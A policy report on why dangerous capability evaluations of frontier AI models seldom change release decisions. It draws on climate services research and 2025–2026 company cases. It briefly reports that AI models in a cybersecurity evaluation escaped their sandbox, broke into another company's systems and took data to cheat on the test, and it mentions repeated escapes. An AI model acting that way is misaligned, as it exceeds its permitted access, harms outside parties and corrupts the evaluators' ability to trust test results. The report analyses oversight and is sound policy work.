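# Why dangerous capability evaluation results often fail to change deployment or policy decisions

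## What these evaluations are and who is meant to act on them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers of the most capable models run these tests before release, and outside research groups and government institutes run their own. The tests mostly cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. The results are meant to help decision-makers, the people or bodies with the power to release, restrict, delay or regulate a model, but they often change nothing. Climate scientists had the same problem decades earlier, and their field calls it the usability gap, which is the gap between information that experts consider useful and information that decision-makers can and do use.

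Biology offers the easiest example. Researchers ask people without expert training to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a live virus. Some of them get a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, and the rest get only the internet. In one such study the people with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The study measured uplift: how much a model improves a person's chance of causing a harm, compared with the tools already available. (Odds are not chances. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about one in three of the group with the model.)

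In cybersecurity, evaluators give a model flawed software and count how many of the flaws it can exploit. To test whether a model can automate AI research, they give it technical tasks and see whether it finishes them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours (Anthropic, 2026).

By Musheno's criterion, a high score on any of these evaluations indicates danger only if the skill weakens a real constraint on a believable route to harm. Whether it does depends on who is using the model. A model that explains uranium enrichment may help a state that already has centrifuges a good deal, but it does little for a person who has none.

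### From a threat to a choice

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators work out how a system could cause harm, design tasks that estimate its ability to do so, try to get the model to perform those tasks, and, if it can, trigger an action such as withholding the model. The last step requires someone to judge what level of risk the score indicates and someone, often a different person, to decide what to do about it. Much of the trouble with these evaluations arises in these two decisions.

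An evaluation starts with a description of the threat. To be usable, the description has to include an actor, what that actor already has, and the outcome. An example is a person with an undergraduate science degree trying to produce a known pathogen. The question "Could this model help with a biological weapon?" is too vague to test.

Evaluators then need a proxy task, a safe stand-in for the harmful act, because they can't ask volunteers to build the weapon. Barnett and Thiergart explain that failure at the proxy is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task. If someone could cause the harm by a route that bypasses the proxy, failure offers no reassurance. Passing can also mislead, because writing a protocol doesn't show that someone can carry it out. CSIS compares the protocol study with a laboratory trial of 153 participants, in which mid-2025 models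 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that researchers show how well a proxy predicts results on similar tasks before they extend its findings to dissimilar ones. Its example threshold is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the results it predicts. This is a modest requirement, since a proxy can meet it while leaving most of the variation unexplained.

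Evaluators then run the model and score it. Elicitation is their effort to draw out its full ability through tools, prompts and repeated attempts, and it can matter more than anything else in the test. On a 2024 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*). Success therefore proves that a model has an ability, but a model that has the ability may still fail if the evaluators did not try hard enough to draw it out.

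Developers know that evaluations can underestimate a model's capabilities, but they do not always use the methods needed to reveal them. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Yet in 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, although it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. Thorough testing is even harder for external evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that they often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time.

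Occasionally a model's behavior during a test is far more informative than its score. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the test.

The fourth link is interpreting the score, which takes judgment rather than measurement. Anthropic sorts its biology and chemistry findings into two levels, roughly CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 and not CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Outside analysts at MCNAIR reviewed the same determination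 for the successor model, Mythos 5.1, and found that most of it rested on the model's failure to supply strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance when people probed it. Careful readers could disagree about which level such evidence supports.

Last, someone chooses. Each link has its own ways of failing:

| Link | What goes wrong there |
|---|---|
| Threat | Evaluators pick a danger without asking which decision the answer could change. |
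| Proxy task | Experts settle the design alone, and decision-makers get an answer to a question they never asked. |
| Elicitation and scoring | A weak attempt produces a low score and hides the model's real ability. |
| Reading the score | The threshold proves too vague to apply once a model comes near it. |
| Reading the score | The score gives no idea of who could now do what harm. |
| Reading the score | The uncertainty comes in a form that nobody can weigh against a choice. |
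| Choice | The body that holds the result has no legal power to act on it. |
| Choice | The body that has the power does not want to use it. |

### Who decides, and what they read

Inside a company, very few people decide what happens to a model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff experts draft the risk assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose.

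The executives can release a model fully, release it with safeguards (filters, access limits, security), release it only to selected customers, delay it, or not release it at all. They can also combine these options in a single launch. For example, Anthropic limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organizations, and deployed a companion model, Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards carried over from an earlier release.

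Regulators can use the law to require tests, documents or safeguards and, where a statute allows it, to restrict a model. People still disagree about how far that power should reach. In a 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic argued that developers of the most capable models should have to test for catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to a government agency with authority to act on the results.

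The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government testing institutes. They have technical staff and can advise, but they cannot forbid a release themselves. Their findings have an effect only if a company or regulator acts on them.

All these people read mostly documents that the developers write. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards each capability calls for, and its capability thresholds are the levels of ability at which it calls for more safeguards or review. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them in writing laws.

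An evaluation result that crosses a threshold does not always oblige a company to do what its framework recommends. The current version of Anthropic's framework separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company declines to commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

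A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe the tests and their results. A risk report is broader and comes out on a regular schedule. Every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the danger that remains after safeguards from all its released models and some internal ones, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that danger. It published the first report under its current policy in February 2026. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research twice, first as it originally received the text and then taking into account changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended that readers rely on the first review. In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models not behaving as their makers intend) from very low to low, according to The Next Web's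 *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### What counts as changing a decision

If a model ships on schedule after an evaluation, whether the evaluation failed depends on what counts as using its results. Researchers who evaluate schools and welfare programs debated a similar question for decades, and Carol Weiss of Harvard did much to shape their answer. They distinguish three kinds of use. Instrumental use changes a decision. Conceptual use, which Weiss called "enlightenment", changes how people think about the problem without changing a particular decision. Symbolic use justifies a decision that someone has already made. The scheme is often attributed to Weiss, but *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016) credits the first two terms to Robert Rich and the third to Karin Knorr.

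The borders between instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use are blurry, and Alkin and King quote a helpful test from the researcher Donald Pelz. The use is instrumental if the evidence persuades someone to take option A over option B, conceptual if it strengthens the belief of someone who had already settled on B, and symbolic if it helps to defend B before a committee or the public.

Claude Opus 5 is a possible AI example of instrumental use. Anthropic judged that the model's chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5, and therefore gave it the same protections as an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The assessment could have affected this decision even though the safeguards stayed the same, but only if a worse assessment would have led to stronger ones, and a system card cannot prove that.

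Conceptual use is easier to document. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but conceded in the same announcement that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company had changed its view of what its tests could settle. Because of those doubts, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so in this case the conceptual use also led to action.

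Symbolic use is rarely visible from outside, so this example is hypothetical. A company's executives set a launch date in March. In April, an evaluation finds the model below every threshold, and the company cites the result in the system card as the reason release is safe. If a bad result would not have moved the date, the evaluation only justified a decision already made. Readers of the system card can't tell whether this happened, because the card would look the same if the executives had been ready to cancel.

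Weiss thought direct, instrumental use of research was uncommon. Conaway quotes her 1977 remark that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Ten years later, in *Evaluation for Decisions*, Weiss told evaluators that they had been writing for a "benevolent despot" who would hear the results and act on them. In real programs, many people with opposing interests had a say, and some decisions accumulated from small steps that nobody recognized as decisions at the time.

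AI companies look more promising on this count. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* lists the conditions that Weiss thought must all hold for a commissioned study to change a decision. The first two are a well-defined decision and people with the authority to make it, and a model release under a policy like Anthropic's has both. Her later conditions are much harder to meet. The findings must be clear-cut and well supported, arrive while the decision is still open, and not run against strong political interests. A disputed reading of CB-2 is not clear-cut, and the strong interests at a company are commercial as well as political.

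Conceptual use might make up for some of this, but it can be slow. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, a set of class notes from a talk by Weiss, describes D.A.R.E., a program in which American police officers taught schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Evaluations found that children who took it were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. Districts kept it anyway, some because they had never expected it to work and valued the friendly contact with the police. Many eventually cut it back or dropped it, but this was about eight years after the first evidence, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months.

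## What climate services research learned about unused information

Seasonal climate forecasts took even longer than the D.A.R.E. findings to change what people did. In the early 1980s scientists could not fully monitor an El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world, even during one. By 1995 they could track the ocean daily, and they later issued reasonably accurate forecasts up to a year ahead for some parts of the world. Few American water managers had started using these forecasts by the late 1990s, although the forecasters had expected them to be early and eager users. A manager who knows that a dry winter is likely can keep more water in the reservoir, and even a rough forecast ought to help someone who would otherwise plan for an average year.

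Many farmers and planners ignored climate forecasts too. Researchers have spent more than twenty years trying to explain why, mostly in the field of climate services, which produces and delivers climate information for use in decisions. Many of their explanations have little to do with forecast accuracy.

### Why water managers did without forecasts

Rayner, Lach and Ingram (2005), in *Weather Forecasts are for Wimps*, looked for the reasons inside the water agencies. Their team conducted more than 120 interviews in Southern California, the Pacific Northwest and the Washington, DC, area. They started with people who used or could have used the forecasts, and asked each one who else to talk to. This method traces how information moves through an organization well, but the sample is not random, so the study cannot show what share of managers held any particular view.

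Most of the managers said that the forecasts were unreliable, with some justification. Forecasts at the time had a slightly better than even chance of correctly predicting whether temperature and rainfall would be above, below or at the monthly average, and only for regions covering several states. But just one interviewee had any direct information about their accuracy. Several wanted 90% confidence but could give little reason for that number. One emergency manager in California paid a consultant for forecasts that were based on the government's and that he doubted were any better. He thought they were worth the money partly because they arrived every Friday at four, in time to plan weekend staffing.

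Fear of blame seems to be a better explanation than inaccuracy for why water managers ignore forecasts. Water agencies try not to attract attention, and one sign of success that managers mentioned was that "the governor's not calling my boss". Rayner and colleagues reconstructed the outcomes managers expected. After a good year, a manager goes unnoticed whether they followed the usual procedure or tried a new method. After a bad year, the public soon forgets if the manager followed the usual procedure, but "heads will roll" if the manager tried a new method. Managers therefore have reason to ignore even an accurate forecast, because the public gets most of the benefit and they take the blame if using it ends badly.

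Rules and contracts left managers little room to use the forecasts in any case. The US Army Corps of Engineers sets water levels that operators of flood-control dams must follow, and its approval of a technique protects anyone who later has to justify using it. Corps staff told the researchers that bringing an innovation into practice takes 10 to 15 years. The forecasts also covered areas too large for managers' needs. An official in Southern California explained that it can rain in one canyon and not in the next.

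Almost everyone thought the forecasts would be valuable to somebody else. Water suppliers recommended them to hydroelectric generators, who they thought could use them to plan power sales. The generators described their own legal constraints and suggested emergency managers. The emergency managers were satisfied with three-to-five-day forecasts and suggested irrigators. The irrigators already used seasonal forecasts of their own and wanted five or more years of evidence that the new ones were better.

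A few people were better off without the information. The construction manager at one Californian utility preferred less skillful forecasts, because he had to put in disruptive erosion protection whenever forecasters predicted a storm, but nobody held him responsible for a storm they had missed.

Fear of blame could also make people act on a forecast. During the 1997 El Niño, emergency managers who said they needed proven accuracy nevertheless sandbagged buildings and plugged holes in manhole covers because the public was worried. Rayner and colleagues concluded that when the possible harm is catastrophic, managers will act on probabilities as low as 50% so that nobody can accuse them of ignoring a warning.

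The study does not assume that using forecasts more would have been better. An agency that relies on forecasts can run its reservoirs with a smaller safety margin, and one drought or flood could then wipe out everything it had saved. Some of the managers' caution may have benefited their customers.

About 15 years later, researchers went back to the same organizations in the Pacific Northwest. *Are forecasts still for wimps?* (2017) reports that short-term forecasts and real-time monitoring had become an important part of water decisions, although most users knew little about how the forecasts were made. Technically trained staff used downscaled global climate models to plan infrastructure. People often mentioned seasonal forecasts, the subject of the original research, as context for planning, which is conceptual use in Weiss's terms.

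### From useful to usable

Lemos, Kirchhoff and Ramprasad (2012), in *Narrowing the climate information usability gap*, built a model from findings like these. Information starts out useful, meaning its producers believe it could help someone, and becomes usable when a particular user can work it into a particular decision. The same rainfall forecast might be usable for an irrigator but only useful for the city downstream. Whether useful information becomes usable depends on what Lemos and colleagues call fit, interplay and interaction.

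Fit is the user's judgment of whether information meets a need and whether they could act on it. That judgment depends on how accurate, timely and relevant the user thinks the information is. A manager who thinks a forecast is no better than chance won't use it, however accurate it has been. Perceptions of fit can change quickly after a crisis or a change of leadership, even if the information stays the same.

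Interplay is how new information combines with a user's existing knowledge, routines and rules. In the US Southwest, researchers built customized climate information into models of the water system, but managers did not use it and relied instead on established routines, including those embedded in environmental impact statements. By contrast, severe water shortages in Australia led managers to think that not using climate information was the riskier choice, because their constituents would not accept planners ignoring a known risk.

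Interaction is contact between the people who produce information and the people who might use it. It increases use directly by building trust. Water managers in the Pacific Northwest trusted climate models partly because they had watched the models develop over the years. Interaction also increases use indirectly, by changing fit and interplay. A user learns what a range of uncertainty means for their decision, and a producer might learn that the decision is made in October, so a December forecast comes too late to be useful.

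This much contact between producers and users is expensive, and users far outnumber producers. Lemos and colleagues suggest cheaper ways to reach most users. Producers can "wholesale" information to agencies and interest groups that influence many other users, or "retail" it in packages for local farmers and water managers. They can also add related data, such as planting dates and crop insurance, or restate a general forecast as the percentage chance of an event that would affect a user's budget.

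The review proposes this model but does not test it, and most of the evidence for it comes from case studies of seasonal forecasts. Fit, interplay and interaction also affect one another, so an analyst could attribute almost any failure to any of them. The model is probably more useful as a checklist than as an explanation. Whether joint design leads to more use is a separate empirical question.

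### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argue in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* that people may ignore information that falls short on salience, credibility or legitimacy. Information is salient if it bears on a choice people face and reaches them in time. It is credible if they think it meets scientific standards. It is legitimate if they think the process behind it was fair and considered their interests. Scientists have traditionally put most of their effort into credibility.

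The early work of the IPCC, the international panel that assesses climate science, was salient because governments had asked for it, as Cash and Clark noted in *From science to policy* (2001). Peer review and careful vetting of participants made it credible. But participants from developing countries began to question its legitimacy because it included too few of their scientists and perspectives. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked salience. It may well have been state-of-the-art science, but its main audience, the countries in the biodiversity treaty, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it.

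People can judge the same research differently. State officials may accept a peer-reviewed study of an aquifer that local landowners reject because they think the geologists don't understand conditions on their land. Improving one quality of the research can also damage another. Inviting decision-makers to help choose the questions makes the answers more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science.

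Cash and colleagues compared two regions that received El Niño forecasts. In the American-affiliated Pacific islands, a center founded in 1994 met regularly with water managers, farmers and emergency officials and used their local rainfall and streamflow data. It answered both to the federal agency that funded it and to local agencies that could withdraw. Its forecasts did well on all three tests. Southern Africa had no such center, and farmers there often got forecasts late, did not know how to interpret them, or could not afford to act on them. The comparison suggests that the center helped, but the two regions differ in too many other ways to credit it with the whole difference.

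The group's later article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), argues that efforts to link science to action are more likely to work when they raise salience, credibility and legitimacy together. It draws on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on communication during volcanic crises. The scheme's weakness is that it does not specify how much of each quality is enough, and Cash and colleagues had found no formula for balancing them. It is therefore much easier to say which quality an ignored report lacked than to predict which reports people will ignore.

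### Better data, same decisions

By 2021, the slogan in climate services was that information should be "useful, useable and used". The last word matters because people can have usable information and not use it. California's erosion rules made storm forecasts usable for the construction manager, but he would have preferred to do without them.

In *Climate services promise better decisions but mainly focus on better data*, Findlater, Webber and colleagues (2021) analyzed 27 interviews with experts and found that public-sector climate services had mostly not lived up to their aim of improving decisions. The services concentrated on products such as data, neglected working with users, and relied on broad assumptions about what users wanted. They measured their success by estimating the economic value of their products and did not evaluate whether anyone's decisions had improved. Findlater and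 colleagues attribute these habits to the norms and institutions of climate science, and they argue that bringing in social scientists is necessary but would not be enough. Interviews like these can show where the effort goes but not how many decisions improved.

*Mind the Gap* (2020) gives a more detailed picture of what users lack. Its researchers studied two online climate services in two Dutch regions, through 11 interviews and a focus group in each region. They looked at four parts of a service: its audience, its purpose, its information and its visual format. For each part they asked whether it was right for the job (validity), whether people could understand it (readability) and whether people could adapt it (interactivity). This gives twelve possible gaps:

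| Part of the service | Validity gap | Readability gap | Interactivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | The content does not concern these people. | The presentation is unfamiliar to them. | They lack the skills to operate it. |
| Purpose | The information is correct but does not suit their task. | They cannot tell what the service is for. | They cannot turn it to a new use. |
| Information | The data are wrong or missing. | They cannot tell what the data mean. | They cannot add or correct data. |
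| Visual format | A map or graph is the wrong way to show this. | They cannot decode the map or graph. | They cannot zoom in or switch layers. |

All twelve turned up, but very unevenly. Most strikingly, 36 statements were about information that was correct but did not suit the user's purpose, often because it was too coarse. A farming organization, for example, already knew the global picture and wanted soil data for each square meter. Only one statement was a complaint that a service had chosen the wrong kind of visual. Some complaints were about errors, as when a flood model showed two meters of water in a city where the municipality considered that physically impossible. The sample was small, and people may not think much about visual formats, so the counts are only a rough guide to what bothered these users.

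Some users may not need the information at all. For *A behavioral change approach to understanding true demand for future climate information*, Rüsenberg and Fleischhut (2026) held focus groups with 24 experts in German farming and forestry about predictions for the coming months, years and decade. Only two of the experts, both modelers, used such predictions, and they did so for research. None knew of anyone who used them in practice. Rüsenberg and Fleischhut distinguish several reasons for this. Demand is masked when people don't know enough to see how a prediction would help, blocked when money, rules or supply chains prevent them from acting on it, and unexpressed when they have no motivation to ask for it.

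In other cases there is no demand for the information, because people already have a reasonable way to cope. Foresters plan for the worst case, and farmers and foresters both spread their risks. These strategies do not need a precise prediction, and they can work better than a plan that relies on one. For example, during a run of dry years, some German farmers switched to wheat that matures before the summer drought, and the protein content of that wheat fell sharply when wet years came.

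### How far the comparison with AI holds

Seasonal forecasters find out within months whether they were right, and Cash and colleagues note that their credibility can grow as users see the results. AI evaluators seldom have that chance. If they conclude that a model gives little help with a biological weapon and no attack follows, that is weak evidence that they were right, because such attacks are very rare anyway. If they conclude that the model is dangerous and the company adds safeguards, the absence of an attack is just as hard to interpret. Cybersecurity evaluators have more to check their results against, since real break-ins are common, and the one at Hugging Face began inside an evaluation. In biology, evaluators can at least compare a cheap test with a more realistic one, as CSIS did with the protocol study and the laboratory trial.

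The lack of a track record may matter less than it seems, however, because hardly any water managers looked up how well the forecasts had done, even though they could have. Cash and colleagues observe that people who cannot judge technical work themselves go by who took part, how they worked and which organizations backed it. Executives and regulators will have to judge most AI evaluations this way, so outside review, such as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, has to provide some of the evidence of reliability that a forecaster gets from the next season's weather.

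A weather service makes no money from a mild winter, but an AI developer often tests its own product and can sell it sooner if the score is low. Climate researchers found self-interest mainly among users of climate information. Inside an AI company, the people who produce a result and the people who act on it have the same employer and can talk whenever they like, so more contact is unlikely to solve much. It could help more between outside evaluators and the companies or regulators they inform, who know less about each other's work. But the trade-off between salience and credibility is also sharper in AI. An evaluator who settles the questions with a company will produce more relevant answers, but others will have more reason to doubt them. Legitimacy in climate work was largely about whose views the experts had considered, but in AI it also has to cover who pays the evaluator and who can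 edit the report.

Rapid change in AI models is a problem for any remedy that depends on years of trust. A seasonal forecast goes out of date as fast as an AI model does, but El Niño itself changes little between forecasts, so experience with old forecasts remains valuable. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and last year's test may be too easy to give a meaningful result. The routine for using results can still carry over from one model to the next. Rayner and colleagues advised putting forecasts into tools and procedures that an organization already accepts, and evaluators can likewise put their results into release reviews and regular risk reports. Rayner and colleagues expected this to take at least 15 years in the water sector. A company can rewrite its own release procedure far more quickly, though a regulator working under a statute may not be able to.

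AI evaluators also have a clear advantage over climate services, which must reach huge numbers of farmers, utilities and local governments. Lemos and colleagues worried about the resources that close contact with so many users would take. Only about a dozen AI companies have published safety frameworks, and few people in each decide on a release, so evaluators could realistically learn how nearly all of these decisions are made.

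The warning from Findlater and colleagues about better data also applies to AI. A more accurate test will not help if no decision depends on what it measures, no matter who runs the test or how often models change. But AI evaluators have more reason than climate scientists to keep improving their data. In the Naptime project, better supporting software raised a model's score so much that the original score was not good enough to act on. The German finding applies more directly. A company that already plans to give a model its strongest safeguards as a precaution may have no use for a precise estimate of how close the model is to the threshold for them.

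Fear of blame probably affects AI executives too, although no one has done a comparable interview study with them. A company's usual procedure is to release on schedule. An executive who delays a model because of a warning faces obvious consequences and can rarely prove that the delay prevented anything. The emergency managers of 1997 acted on an uncertain forecast, but sandbags are cheap and the public was already alarmed. Holding back a flagship model costs far more. The Australian water managers used climate information because they expected their constituents to blame them for ignoring a known risk. AI executives might feel the same pressure, but only if people outside the company knew about the warning.

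## When test results changed company release decisions

AI companies changed some release decisions in 2025 and 2026 after dangerous capability evaluations. Most of the well-documented cases involve Anthropic and OpenAI. In nearly all of these cases, the company still released the model, but with stronger safeguards, to fewer customers, or a few weeks later. It is harder to show that the evaluations caused the changes, because companies seldom publish what they had planned before they saw the results, and they had other reasons to be careful, including break-ins by their own models and resignations among safety staff.

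### How to tell whether a result mattered

The most useful evidence that a test result changed a release decision is a dated record of the company's plan from before the test. Suppose a company writes in March that it will launch a model in May with its usual safeguards. In April the model gets a worrying score, and the company launches it in June with stronger safeguards. The score probably influenced the decision. Without the March plan, nobody outside the company could tell whether the launch had been postponed or was always due in June.

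A record of the options that executives considered helps too. If they considered only a full release, the score could affect little more than the wording of the system card.

The change also has to be specific enough to check, such as a later release date, a shorter customer list or a new filter. A promise to keep monitoring a model is weak evidence that test results changed a decision, because the company would probably have monitored it anyway.

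Even good records can be consistent with several explanations for a company's decision. A company might delay a launch because it is short of computing power, then cite the test because that sounds better. Comparing two models that the same company released at around the same time can help narrow down the explanations. If the models had different test results and the company treated them differently, the results are a more likely explanation. It also helps if the company published in advance what it would do at each capability threshold, since it then has less freedom to choose a reason afterward.

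A company's decision not to release a model is little evidence by itself that test results influenced the decision. Anthropic's staff heavily use an internal model called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but the company has no plans to release it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had not put Model 2 through its full set of pre-release tests, so failing those tests cannot be why the company is withholding it.

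### Safeguards added as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All of Anthropic's earlier models had launched under the weaker ASL-2. Anthropic applied the stronger protections without having determined that Opus 4 needed them. Its policy at the time required them for any model it could not show to be sufficiently far below the relevant threshold, and also allowed it to apply them when it was unsure.

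The new protections included classifiers, programs that checked what users typed and what the model answered, and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related material. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around them. The company also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large, copying them out under this limit would take a long time, giving staff a better chance of noticing a theft.

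The evaluation was only part of the reason Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4. When the company launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it judged ASL-3 unnecessary but warned that models in the near future might need it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic then began preparing the protections before it had a model that required them. By the time staff tested Opus 4, the company was ready to apply ASL-3 and had little to lose by doing so.

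Yet the tests do seem to have affected which models got the protections. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation as Opus 4, stayed under ASL-2, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes it as noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry than the later Opus 4.6. This comparison is only suggestive, because Opus models are also more capable in general and Anthropic may have been more cautious with them for that reason.

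Anthropic's safeguard classifiers were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later searched these exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anyone who judged the Opus 4 decision by Anthropic's 2025 announcement would have given it slightly too much credit.

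OpenAI took a similar precaution in biology a few weeks later. In June 2025, its models were approaching High capability in biology, the level below Critical in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and tighter security, according to its later statement *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Because OpenAI had announced its plans a month earlier, its forecast of future capabilities probably mattered more than any score the agent received.

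By the end of 2025 OpenAI was planning for cybersecurity in the same way. The success rate of its models in hacking exercises rose from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. In December the company began to assume that new models could reach High, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*. Once a company assumes that a model is at High, only an unusually low score, or one near Critical, could change its plans.

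Google DeepMind's framework includes an early-warning stage. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but was still below the higher, critical level. Google released the model and responded to the result by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. The result changed how Google prepared for later models but had no visible effect on this release.

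### Restricted and delayed releases

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available and would instead offer it to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. During testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributes the decision largely to these abilities.

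Anthropic's safety framework did not require the restriction, as the company says in a footnote. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models and automated research, and Anthropic rated the risk in each area as low or very low. So its executives restricted the release because of a result for which the framework had no threshold. This is evidence that companies sometimes act on evaluations even when their own rules don't require it. However, Anthropic could also have released the model widely without breaking its rules.

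Anthropic has not published a launch plan from before the tests, but its past practice gives some indication of what it had planned. Before this model, it had never published a system card without putting the model on general sale, so a general release would have been normal. The timing is also consistent with a change of plan. An early version went into internal use on February 24, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's own systems, and the announcement came six weeks later.

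The restricted release also had commercial advantages. According to Willison, the partners in the defensive program, Project Glasswing, included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft and Google, and Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits. The program gave Anthropic good publicity and closer ties with some very large customers. These benefits may have made the decision easier, but Anthropic could have had most of them while also selling the model to everyone else. The restriction was short. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic released a safer version in June.

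OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of a test delaying a release. On August 7, 2026, the company announced that, after several days of internal evaluations, it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and expanded its testing.

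Further tests confirmed the concern. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of writing attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In tests led by experts, it took control of a computer through a protected browser, which only had to open a file. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the Critical level, where it had never placed a model before.

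That conclusion came on September 1, and OpenAI released the model two days later. A limited group of organizations got it first, and paying customers were due to get it within days, but only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse the other 8.5%, but OpenAI had other protections, including classifiers and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

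The evaluation almost certainly affected the release. OpenAI had published the threshold years earlier, announced the result the day after reaching it, and made changes that outsiders could identify. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of "their plans to delay the release", which implies an earlier schedule. The original launch date is not public, so nobody outside the company knows how long the delay was.

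Several other things could have contributed. OpenAI's models had escaped their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. Earlier in the week of the announcement, OpenAI staff had told a security conference that the company was already slowing its testing to improve security. Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that senior safety staff had left and that OpenAI was preparing for an expected public share offering. The limits on cybersecurity access also suited OpenAI's business, since the company regarded sales to companies defending themselves as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

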